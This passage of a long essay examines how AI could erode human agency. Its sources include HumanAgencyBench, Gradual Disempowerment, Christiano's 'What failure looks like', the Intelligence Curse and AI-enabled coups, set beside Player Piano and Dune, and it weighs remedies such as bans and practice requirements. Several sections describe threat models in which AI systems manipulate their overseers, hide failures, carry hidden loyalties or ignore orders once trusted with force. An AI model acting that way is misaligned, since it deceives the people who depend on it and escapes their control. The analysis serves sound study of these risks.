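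The judge was OpenAI's o3, which also judged its own responses. Three other AI models ranked 20 of the 25 in much the same order, but AI judges may make the same mistakes, so Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the responses. The agreement between o3 and the average human score was 0.58, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32.

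So o3 was closer to the average opinion than the typical person was, which is somewhat reassuring. But the 0.32 shows how much people disagree about these behaviours, and averaging their opinions doesn't make them right. Sturgeon and colleagues don't treat the human scores as the truth either. When they looked at disagreements between o3 and the humans, they tended to side with o3, and they suggest the humans may have lacked knowledge or time. Agreement between o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was lowest on encouraging learning, the behaviour most closely related to enfeeblement.

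A more basic limit is that *HumanAgencyBench* tests only single replies to imaginary users, so it can't show whether real people become more capable, or decide more for themselves, after months of using a model that scores well. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest randomised trials in education to find out, and ask developers not to treat the scores as something to maximise.

### The right to take it easy

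Some people would prefer a model with a low score. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that an experienced user may want a best guess immediately instead of a clarifying question. Someone else may want machines to do nearly everything for her. Stopping her for her own good would be paternalism, which is what makes the humanoids so hard to bear.

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that she would be making a terrible mistake. He imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and makes better decisions than people can. Everyone would then resemble an adult under conservatorship, whose guardian makes the decisions that the adult can't make well. People could decide for themselves and do worse, or submit to the AI. Krook holds that no reward can make up for lost autonomy. He compares people who accept such a life to the "happy slaves" described by American pro-slavery writers, and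 cites Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

The comparison is a good reason to doubt Underhill when he says he is happy, but a poor argument against someone who knows the alternatives, could go back to them and still prefers her chair. Slaves couldn't leave, and Douglass argued that they weren't happy. Krook also assumes that nothing could compensate for a loss of autonomy, but monks and soldiers give up much of the control over their lives for reasons most people respect.

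In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would live for if technology had solved their practical problems. Jobs would go first, but he also considers a world where even exercise, study and bringing up children no longer require human effort because machines or drugs get better results. He thinks life could still be very good. People could enjoy themselves, do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals, as players do in a game. They could also honour commitments and traditions that a machine can't honour for them. John Danaher defends a life of games in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), although he worries about what automation does to people's agency.

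These arguments are stronger against the fear of being useless than against the fear of being helpless. A woman who spends her days rock climbing is neither bored nor feeble, and the passengers on the *Axiom* would be much better off if they took up a sport. But the skills people keep up for pleasure may not include the ones they need to judge what their machines are doing, or to manage without the machines if they later decide to.

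Whether people can change their minds later matters a great deal. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended people's right to live as they please, even foolishly, but he denied that anyone may sell himself into slavery, because that choice gives up all later ones. By this standard, a retired engineer is entitled to let machines run her house, and nobody should force her to do the work herself, because she knows what she has given up and could probably take most of it back.

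Her choice can't settle the matter for her grandchildren. The first passengers on the *Axiom* signed up for five years, but their descendants never agreed to live there. In the ship's nursery, a robot teaches the babies that B is for Buy n Large, their very best friend. Making those children learn to walk would also be paternalism, but of the kind every parent practises.

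## Institutions that no longer need people, and the people who own the machines

Unlike the passengers on the *Axiom*, the workers in Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) lose their influence even though they can still do the jobs that machines have taken. Vonnegut got the idea at General Electric, where in 1949 he saw a computer-operated machine cutting parts for jet engines, a job that had needed a highly paid machinist. The invention made perfect sense to him, but he thought it was bad luck for people who got their dignity from their work.

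In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, managers and engineers learn to run America's factories almost without workers while the workers are away fighting a war. Ten years after the war, the city of Ilium, New York, has three parts. The managers, engineers and civil servants live in one, the machines fill another, and almost everybody else lives across the river in Homestead. Few people's daily routines would change if the bridge across the river were destroyed. A computer called EPICAC works out how many refrigerators the economy can absorb. The people of Homestead have food, houses and appliances, and most of the men can choose between the army and a public-works corps.

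In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, Paul Proteus, who manages the Ilium Works, once helped record the movements of Rudy Hertz, a machinist close to retirement, as Hertz turned a shaft on a lathe. Hertz was pleased to be chosen out of thousands for his skill. With the tape, Paul can now make one shaft or a thousand without Hertz, and he supposes that the old man is dead or senile.

In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, rebels eventually rise up, and the crowd wrecks every machine it can find, useful or not. The revolt fails, and the remaining rebels eagerly repair what they destroyed. The Irish Times' *Kurt Vonnegut’s dystopian future has come to pass* attributes this to Vonnegut's pessimism. LitCharts' study guide, *Player Piano*, describes a crowd gathering around a broken soda machine, which an unemployed man fixes in the novel.

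The repairs at the end show that Homestead is still full of skilled people, though the ending may also look like a joke about people who can't live without gadgets. The people making the repairs enjoy the work because, for a day, somebody needs them. But they have lost their bargaining power, because a strike in Homestead, which could have closed the factory before the war, would now stop nothing.

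In his foreword, Vonnegut wrote that people's lives and freedom in 1952 depended largely on managers and engineers. In the novel, even they can lose their jobs to machines. Bud Calhoun, who manages the petroleum terminal, loses his job after inventing a device that does it.

### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that almost everyone could end up in Bud Calhoun's position. The ICML conference published a version of it as a position paper. It begins from the claim that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because they needed people to take part:

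| System | What it has needed from people | What could replace them | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work, and the spending that wages pay for | AI workers, and firms that sell mostly to each other | Wages and the power to strike |
| State | Taxes, soldiers and officials | Taxes on AI firms, automated weapons and offices | The power to withhold taxes or refuse orders |
| Culture | People who make things, pay attention to them and pass them on | AI systems that write, recommend and keep people company | Influence over which ideas spread |

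Competition then drives the replacement. A company that keeps its human staff after its rivals switch to cheaper AI loses customers, and a government that keeps slow human officials falls behind other governments. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist to be replaced by those who don't. This can happen without anyone wanting the outcome, and each step may be as hard to notice as the ones in Butler's treatise.

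People who lose power in one system would normally use another to defend themselves. Workers who lose their jobs can vote for a party that promises to protect employment. But the companies that replaced them are getting richer and can spend more on lobbying and shaping public opinion, while the workers have less to spend on unions, newspapers and campaigns. If the companies get the laws they want, they become even richer. Losing economic power therefore weakens people's influence over the state and the culture, which makes further economic losses harder to prevent.

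Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence over these systems with effectively no way to regain it, and they count this as an existential catastrophe even if people survive. They reason that people reverse bad arrangements through strikes, votes, money and refusing to obey orders, all of which would have stopped working.

The word "only" in the starting claim is too strong. The economy of the American South depended on enslaved people's work but did not serve them. Work gives people leverage over an institution only when they can withhold it, so being needed is not enough. Being needed may not always be necessary either, since governments pay pensions to people who have stopped working. But pensioners vote, and workers expect to become pensioners, so their case doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

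The claim that disempowerment would be permanent also needs separate support. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that handing decisions to AI doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still have the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. To show that a loss is permanent, someone would have to explain why none of these still offered a realistic way back. They consider a permanent loss possible but don't estimate its probability.

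Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require anyone to lose a skill, but *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a process in which people do. First, outrage over selected issues makes public debate look like a waste of time. Governments then hand more decisions to AI, people get worse at making them, and eventually nobody can challenge what the AI decides. People keep their votes and official positions throughout. The process could stop at any step. For example, a parliament might respond to a bad debate by improving its procedures.

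Sharma and colleagues, who looked for disempowerment in conversations with Claude, suggest that the process might begin with teams of people and AI. People will probably have to compete with these teams before they compete with AI systems working alone. If the people in the teams let the AI's judgments replace their own, and the teams still win because they are faster, more and more of the important work will reflect values that nobody quite holds.

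### Christiano's slow failure

Some of this argument appeared earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019), a post by the American alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He rejected the usual picture of a powerful AI that takes its makers by surprise. He began by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that matter. Persuading someone to vote for a candidate is easier than helping them work out whether they should, and a police force can reduce reported crime without preventing any. Trial and error works well on measurable goals, and machine learning makes it far more powerful, so Christiano expected the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal to widen.

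*What failure looks like* describes a scenario that Christiano called "going out with a whimper", and it is rather like a well-run version of Ilium, the automated city in *Player Piano*. Investors own shares in very profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. The police make people feel safe by hiding their failures. People do get richer for a while, and intelligent observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. Some states slow down and quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

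He was describing what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues think something similar could happen even if researchers succeed, because a system that does what a company wants will help the company replace its staff.

On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Christiano explained why people couldn't undo such a change late in the process. He compared it to handing all the work to 100 billion employees who are collectively much more powerful than their employers. Almost everyone who does anything in the world would then oppose going back. Butler made a similar point about steam, except that in his version people can't go back because they would starve, not because the machines could stop them.

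In the discussion under his post, Christiano said that humanity might lose control only shortly before an enormous acceleration in technology, and that the slow period he had described could look quite brief to an onlooker. He also thought it more likely than not that people would solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### A state that no longer lives on wages

Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year. At first £70 billion comes from taxes on wages, £5 billion from five AI firms of equal size, and £25 billion from everything else. A generation later the total is the same, but wages bring in £10 billion, the AI firms £80 billion and everything else £10 billion. The table shows how four events would affect the government's budget over a year, again with invented numbers:

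| Event | When wages pay for the state | When AI firms pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| Better schools cost £4 billion and raise wages by a tenth | £3 billion better off | £3 billion worse off |
| Cheap electricity for AI firms costs £4 billion and raises the tax they pay by a tenth | £3.5 billion worse off | £4 billion better off |
| A tenth of workers strike for the whole year | £7 billion worse off | £1 billion worse off |
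| One AI firm moves abroad | £1 billion worse off | £16 billion worse off |

A finance minister who cared only about revenue would build schools and worry about unions as long as most of that revenue came from people's work. Once machines produced most of it, she would build power stations instead and worry about the five chief executives who controlled the machines.

Ministers have other reasons to pay attention to citizens. A tenth of the voters can still do a government as much harm at an election as they could before. If AI made the country richer, the government could also afford to be generous. With revenue of £300 billion, it could easily spend £3 billion on schools, and the schools might be better than the old ones. But they would now be a gift, and if a later government withdrew it, citizens could punish that government only by voting against it. Some countries already live mostly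 on money that their citizens did not earn, so their history gives some idea of whether voting is enough.

### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future economy run by AI with a country whose economy depends on oil. Their title refers to the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to do worse in the long run than countries without them. The economist Richard Auty coined the term in 1993, and fellow economist Paul Krugman calls the idea "familiar though controversial".

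In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. A government that gets its money from oil needs only enough workers to extract and ship it, so it gains little from educating everyone else. They expect AI that can replace human labour to have the same effect. They accept that parents might always prefer a human teacher, but say this doesn't help if nobody has a reason to fund the school.

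Drago and Laine also say the curse is taking hold when other countries' government revenue begins to look like that of countries rich in oil or minerals. Oil brings in about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, and mining brings in about a third of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's. In the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022.

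However, Norway and the Congo get similar shares of their revenue from resources. Norway has put its oil money into a fund worth more than $300,000 for each citizen, while nearly three quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. A government that gets a high share of its revenue from resources may be able to get away with neglecting its people, but it won't necessarily do so.

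Dictatorships also differ in how well they provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same ruler from the 1970s onwards. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that such differences arise because rulers who feared an uprising built hospitals and schools.

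This supports Kulveit and colleagues in one way, since it suggests that even a dictator who doesn't need his people's taxes has to respond to their ability to overthrow him. Drago and Laine doubt that this ability would protect anyone from a ruler with advanced AI, who could detect plots early and use cheap autonomous drones against a crowd.

AI differs from oil in several ways, some of which make the prospect worse. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries because its oil will run out, but AI will not. Oil states also need some people to do the work and run the government, while AI could eventually do both. And an oil state sells to countries whose people still earn wages. If AI replaced workers everywhere, it isn't obvious who would buy what it made. Drago and Laine answer that the economy would produce whatever the people with money wanted, whether that was territory or a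 colony on Mars.

Other differences between AI and oil make the outlook better. A country with oil earns a great deal because oil is scarce and buyers can't make their own. If many companies sold equally good AI, competition would push the price down, and most of the benefit would go to the people and firms that used it. Electricity is as essential as oil, but it has not made the owners of power stations into rulers. Drago and Laine expect a few companies and states to control AI because it takes so much money to build. Their argument depends heavily on this prediction, which may or may not prove correct.

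Scholars also disagree about how real the resource curse is. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the United States and Canada became industrial powers partly through resource revenue and stayed democratic. They suggest that the political curse may exist only in certain places, or only since oil prices rose in the 1970s. Drago and Laine themselves cite research finding that countries that were already fairly democratic when they found oil avoided the harm. Norway, for example, had been a stable democracy since 1905. Most of today's rich countries would meet advanced AI as established democracies, much as Norway met oil, so the comparison is more encouraging than the word "curse" suggests.

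Governments might not have much time to adapt. In an earlier version of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago expected the outcome to become irreversible one to five years after AI became better and cheaper than people at most work. He gave no calculation for this range. Many countries would hold only one election in that time, and governments usually take longer than that to rebuild their tax systems.

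### The people who own the machines

In *Dune*, the Reverend Mother says that people who gave up their thinking to machines became the slaves of "other men with machines". She holds those men responsible, whereas nobody plans the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group might use AI to seize control of a country.

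They start from the fact that even dictators rely on other people. Someone has to fire the guns and run the ministries, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, members of an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt collapsed within three days. Davidson and colleagues see three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

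- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them personally.
- Someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that other people then use, for instance in the army.
- Senior people in an AI company or a government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

*AI-enabled coups* names the leaders of top AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup, and says that even established democracies would be at risk. Its argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills that matter for taking power. With weaker AI, a plotter would still need human helpers, who might reveal the plot.

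Citizens could lose their country this way in a few days, without losing any skill. But a slow drift into dependence on machines would make a coup easier. An army that automates to save money also removes the people who might have disobeyed, even if nobody is thinking about coups. A public that can't judge what its machines are doing would also be less likely to discover that they are secretly loyal to someone.

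People who use AI to seize power might not keep it for long. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that a plotter has to trust the AI completely, because he can't easily use people to check on it while he is plotting against them, so if the AI had goals of its own, he would have given it an army. Christiano imagined legitimate leaders losing control in a similar way, when they give their automated forces an order and nothing happens.

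Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to share their best systems with several other parties, and governments to buy from several suppliers, so that no one group has an overwhelming advantage. This makes a coup harder, but it may worsen the slower danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which competition pushes institutions to replace people. Several strong rivals compete harder than a single dominant group would, so they may all automate faster.

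### Whether good advice would stop the drift

Honest AI systems that did what people wanted could presumably warn those people that they were losing control and suggest what to do about it. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about AI risk, raised an early form of this objection in the comments on Christiano's post. He thought the slow failure was unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to improve their other AI systems and undo most of the manipulation, while people who could no longer do this would soon lose everything else.

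*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that handing decisions to AI doesn't have to be bad, and that people could deal with problems as they came up. It describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and suggests that a well-aligned AI might manage hard problems better and leave people with more real control over what happens to them. The paper estimates that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, though the figure is a guess.

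The main reply is that people can see a problem clearly and still be unable to fix it alone. For example, two firms that employ people might each make £10 million. If one automates, it makes £14 million and the other makes £4 million. If both automate, each makes £7 million, because their customers have lost their wages. An honest adviser would tell each firm to automate, since it would make more money whatever the other firm did (£14 million rather than £10 million, or £7 million rather than £4 million). If both follow this advice, each makes £3 million less than before.

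The advisers could also suggest that the firms sign an agreement not to automate. AI might be very good at drafting such an agreement and checking that everybody keeps it. Countries have kept similar agreements about some weapons, but there were fewer countries to monitor than there are companies, and missiles are easier to count than layoffs. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI will improve people's ability to enforce agreements faster than it increases their incentives to break them.

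Another reply is that an AI adviser that does what its operator wants will often be working for an institution, because companies and governments build and run most AI systems. That institution may care less about people than it appears to. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it or shut it down, would solve the problem. It would help anyone who was allowed to give the corrections, but that doesn't include a worker whose employer runs the system.

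*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* doubts that giving every citizen a personal AI would balance power between people and institutions. A corporation can design its AI systems to share information and pursue one plan, while millions of personal AIs would each pursue what their own user wanted. People have formed unions and political parties to overcome this difficulty, and AI could make such groups much easier to organise. But a government might keep the most capable systems for itself, and a personal AI that always obeyed the law might refuse to help with an illegal protest, even if the government had left no legal way to protest.

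The objection is therefore fairly strong for the early stages, when people still have wages, votes and soldiers who might refuse an order, and it weakens as they lose these. People would also have to ask for the warning and act on it, and a company that wants good ratings has little reason to sell an adviser that puts its customers in a bad mood.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. It quotes the modellers Ishizaki and Sugiyama, who admit that their model assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. A war, a financial crash or a public backlash could halt that progress long enough for people to reconsider. But a crisis can also speed it up, as in *Player Piano*, where managers learned to do without workers because of a war.

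### Looking for signs of it

It is currently hard to tell whether gradual disempowerment has begun. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even for military AI, the idea still needs a formal framework that defines it clearly. Kulveit and colleagues say researchers should work out how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, where the points of no return lie, and which countermeasures work. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more facts to support them.

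Labour's share of income is the most obvious measure to watch. In 2014 the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman reported that it had fallen by about five percentage points worldwide since the early 1980s, and attributed roughly half of the fall to cheaper equipment, including computers. This happened long before chatbots, so it shows that machines can shift income from workers to owners, but not that AI has done so. The fall is also far smaller than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. Governments in rich countries still get roughly half of their revenue from income taxes and social security contributions, most of which people pay out of their wages.

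The share also wouldn't show whether a country was more like Norway or the Congo. If it fell to almost nothing, people might be destitute, or they might live comfortably on dividends from a national fund and keep firm control of their government.

The use of AI in government is more directly relevant to the claim. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a self-learning program that picked out claims for checking. Many of the parents fell into debt, and lawyers, journalists and members of parliament took years to expose what had happened. The government resigned over it in January 2021. Officials had trusted a system they couldn't explain, but people outside the tax authority still had the power to make them stop.

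A country could test whether it is losing this power by applying Sienicki and Sienicki's conditions to one office at a time. It could count how often officials overrule the software, check whether their superiors let those decisions stand, and find out how long it would take to change suppliers. It could also switch the system off for a week, while some of the staff still remember how to do the work.

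## Bans, human training and design as remedies

An office could test its dependence on software on a small scale by switching it off for a week. In *Dune*, Herbert imagined a society that had done without computers for ten thousand years. He worked out who would take over the computers' work and what those people could demand in return, though his story can't show what a real ban would do.

### Who does the computers' work in *Dune*

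Noble families employ human computers called Mentats. A Mentat's training starts in infancy, without the child's knowledge. He must later be told, because a Mentat has to choose for himself whether to continue. Paul Atreides learns at fifteen that his teachers have been preparing him this way.

The Atreides family's Mentat, Thufir Hawat, makes the disastrous mistake of believing evidence, planted by the enemy Harkonnens, that Paul's mother is a traitor. The real traitor is the family doctor, Yueh. Nobody checks him because his medical school conditions its graduates never to harm a patient. People trust reliable machines in much the same way. Baron Harkonnen then takes Hawat into his own service, lets him go on blaming the wrong person, and secretly keeps him on a poison that needs a regular antidote. Hawat still reasons brilliantly, but like a computer he depends on whoever supplies his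 facts.

Only the Spacing Guild's navigators can steer ships between the stars. To do it they need a drug, spice, which comes only from the planet Arrakis. The rich also take spice to live longer, and addicts die without it. At the end of the novel Paul threatens to destroy the spice for ever, and the Guild and the Emperor have to give in.

The Bene Gesserit train their bodies as well as their minds. Krašovec (2024), in *The World of Dune as an Alternate Future Without AI*, writes that they can control single muscles, neutralise poisons and choose the sex of their children. He describes this as technology turned inward. The order also places its members beside powerful men as wives, concubines and advisers, and has secretly arranged births among the noble families for many generations. In a passage that *Dune notes* reproduces, the Reverend Mother recoils from Paul's proposal because it implies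 that "men might be bred on the level of animals", although her own order has been doing something very similar.

Krašovec, who teaches at the University of Ljubljana, thinks the whole society of *Dune* follows from its ban on intelligent machines. It has rigid castes, dynasties and royal monopolies instead of a modern country's classes, parties and competing firms. Whoever controls Arrakis gets rich but spends the money on feuds with other families instead of investing it, so new technology comes mostly from war. Krašovec thinks only a society without capitalism could keep intelligent machines out, because competing firms will build anything that makes them faster.

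His argument about competition is close to Butler's, but his conclusion is too strong. Butler's Erewhonians also destroyed their machines, yet they have banks and universities. Two novelists imagined different societies after a ban, so neither outcome can be inevitable. Many real countries ban human cloning and have not become feudal, though that ban costs their economies very little compared with what giving up AI would cost.

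### Whether the ban cured dependence

The Reverend Mother is right that the ban forced some minds to develop. Hawat can do things that no one in a computerised society would have bothered to learn. But most people in the Imperium are not Mentats or navigators, and a farmer on Arrakis is no more able to plot a ship's course than an ancestor who relied on a computer to do it. He now depends on a few schools instead of on machines. This may be worse for him, because a computer program is easy to copy, while a Mentat takes many years to train and works for a duke.

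People also distrusted the humans trained to replace computers. One of Herbert's characters reflects that computers had inspired distrust since the Jihad, and that "old emotions colored the human computer as well".

One great advantage of banning thinking machines is that tyrants would still have to rely on people, who can refuse orders. Near the end of *Dune*, the Emperor has Hawat carry a poisoned needle to kill Paul, and Hawat dies rather than use it. Davidson and colleagues, who studied how someone might use AI to seize a country, regard this kind of refusal as one of the main obstacles to a coup.

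People in the Dune novels also get around the ban. The planet Ix survived the Jihad with its machine industry largely intact, and it sells devices that skirt the law or break it. Its best customers are powerful people, including the emperor Leto, who enforces the ban on everyone else. In the later novels, Ix builds a forbidden machine that can navigate between the stars, which breaks the Guild's monopoly and frees people from a dependence that the ban had created.

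### Three remedies and what each could stop

Few people now propose a ban as broad as Herbert's. Real proposals limit what companies may build, make people practise without machines, or change how the machines respond. They act on different causes:

| Remedy | What it could stop | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on building | Rivals forcing each other to adopt ever more capable AI | Reliance on the AI that people already have |
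| Required practice | Skills fading, or never forming | Workers whom nobody needs, however skilled they are |
| Design | People accepting answers they haven't judged | Users who switch to an easier product |

### Limits on building

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and controllably, and there was "strong public buy-in".

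The paragraph that introduces the statement lists much of what people fear in this report, including economic obsolescence, disempowerment, human extinction, threats to national security, and the loss of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, objected that companies were racing towards AI "designed to replace people". The institute's poll found that 64% of respondents wanted to hold back superintelligence until it was shown to be safe, or permanently, and that 5% supported the present course.

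The two conditions for lifting the prohibition cover less than the introduction does. Scientists would have to agree that people could control the system, but not that people would keep their abilities while using it. Requiring public consent protects human agency in one respect, because it gives people a say before anyone builds the system, but it gives later generations no say. The cruise ship in *WALL-E* might meet both conditions, since its robots are safe and its first passengers chose to board.

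The effect of a ban also depends on how capable an AI must be before the ban applies. A ban on superintelligence might prevent the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which institutions need hardly anyone, but it would leave today's chatbots in classrooms, where GPT-4 has already hindered Turkish pupils' learning of mathematics.

In July 2026, people at AI companies made a more modest request in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed it, including Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The blogger thezvi reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an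 international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories want the ability to slow down, but the text they signed does not call for a stop or a pause now, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They disagree about what should come next. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, while another signatory from OpenAI said he was not in favour of stopping.

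The letter is almost entirely about loss of control. It doesn't mention skills, work, freedom or dignity. It refers to human ability only through the words "understand" and "oversight", but these are important because oversight requires people who are able to do it. If AI does the research, human researchers get less practice at it, and extra time is useful only if they spend it learning what the machines have done, which the letter doesn't require.

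Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, criticised the letter as too soft. He asked how oversight would solve anything once AI systems were improving themselves. thezvi agrees that the letter understates the dangers, but defends its vague wording, which allowed people with very different views to sign.

Another signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, did discuss human agency, though he meant the public's rather than the individual user's. He argued that democracies, not companies, should decide how fast AI advances, and that voters can't decide without knowing what the companies are training and using internally.

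The letter and the statement both address competitive pressure, which neither practice nor good design can remove. The signatories say that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Butler gave the same explanation for why people keep improving machines that they might prefer to do without. Only an agreement among rivals can remove that pressure, and governments would have to enforce it against developers who try to evade it, as Ix does in *Dune*.

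### Keeping people in practice

Aviation has tried hardest to keep people in practice. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, told them that manual handling errors were increasing and that constant use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, but didn't require it. Three years later the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA couldn't say how often airline pilots flew by hand, or whether airlines' training gave the skill enough attention. Since 2019 American airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to recover from stalls and to fly certain departures and arrivals manually.

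Some evidence suggests that practice helps people keep their skills. The psychologists Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice seemed to matter more than long experience. The pilots hadn't been assigned to their routes at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

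However, hand-flying trains manual control more than the thinking that Casner and colleagues found to be weakest, because a pilot can steer well along a course that a computer has chosen. FAA guidance from 2022 covers more of the job, including how pilots monitor the flight path and manage automated systems. A good exercise for the pilots in Casner's simulator would have been to turn off the navigation computer and say where they were.

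Medicine has proposals but few rules. In 2025 Raja-Elie Abdulnour, Brian Gin and Christy Boscardin suggested in the *New England Journal of Medicine* how senior doctors should supervise trainees who use AI. They worry that trainees may never acquire some skills ("never-skilling"), as well as that doctors may lose skills they already have ("deskilling"). Under their method, the supervisor asks the trainee to explain her own reasoning about the patient, give the evidence for it, and say how she used the AI. The method draws on established teaching techniques, but nobody has yet shown that it produces better doctors.

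The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study kept doing plenty of unaided work and apparently got worse anyway, so unaided work alone may not be enough to maintain a skill. They may also have needed someone to tell them what they were missing.

When doctors practise without AI software, they may also miss disease that it would have helped them find. Suppose a doctor does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and finds growths in 36% of patients with the software and 28% without it. (The numbers are invented, but the gap of eight points is about what randomised trials of such software have found.) If a rule makes her do 100 of them unaided, she will find growths in 352 patients instead of 360. The rule is worth having if her assisted rate would otherwise fall by more than 0.8 percentage points, because she would then miss growths in more than eight additional patients. But the 100 patients she examines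 unaided face a higher risk of a missed growth for the benefit of everyone else. Hospitals can avoid this where the doctor can look first and the software can check afterwards, which is easy with an X-ray and harder with a moving camera.

### Rules for schools and universities

Schools can insist on practice more easily than airlines or hospitals, because a pupil's mistakes rarely hurt anyone. In May 2025 China's education ministry issued guidelines that bar primary-school pupils from using open-ended AI tools by themselves. If the fourth-grade result in the calculator studies is a guide, this protects the children who have the most to lose. But a school can't do much about homework, because pupils can use a parent's or older sibling's phone.

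The University of Sydney has stopped trying to police homework. Since 2025 it has divided assessments into "secure" ones, which students complete under supervision, and "open" ones, in which they may use AI. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, a professional body based in Britain, decided to stop offering most of its exams remotely from March 2026 because it could no longer keep up with AI-assisted cheating.

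No one knows yet whether students learn more under these rules, because the rules are new and few experiments have tested them. A supervised examination measures what a student can do alone. It may also give her a reason to learn, which matters if Russell is right that people study largely because society rewards them for it.

The evidence for frequent small tests is stronger. In 2006 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students either reread a short passage several times or read it once and then try repeatedly to recall it. A week later, those who had practised recall remembered 61% of it, compared with 40% for those who had reread it. Yet the students who reread had been more confident that they would remember. People are poor judges of which kind of study works, whether they use AI tutors or textbooks.

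### The Catholic argument for human judgment

All of these rules treat practice as a way to get better results, so they would lose their purpose if machines became reliable enough. The Catholic Church gives a reason that does not depend on results. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, holds that only a human being can be a moral agent, someone who decides freely and answers for the consequences. A judge who signs whatever sentence a machine recommends has given up this responsibility, even if every sentence is fair. The note also criticises educational software that gives students answers instead of leading them to find their own.

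Pope Leo XIV has since made the subject a main concern of his papacy. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the condition of industrial workers. Soon after his election, Leo XIV said he had chosen his name partly because AI was another industrial revolution, with new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. The comparison makes AI a matter of work and power as well as private conscience, much as *Player Piano* does.

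Someone who doesn't share the Church's view of the person can still accept part of this argument. Most people would want a human being to be accountable for a prison sentence, though fewer would insist on it for a train timetable. The argument gives little help with the many decisions in between.

### Designs that make people think first

In 2021 the computer scientists Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested whether a program could make people think before they accepted its advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a healthier one. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants simply saw the suggestion, with or without an explanation. Others had to decide for themselves before they saw it, wait for it to appear, or click to ask for it.

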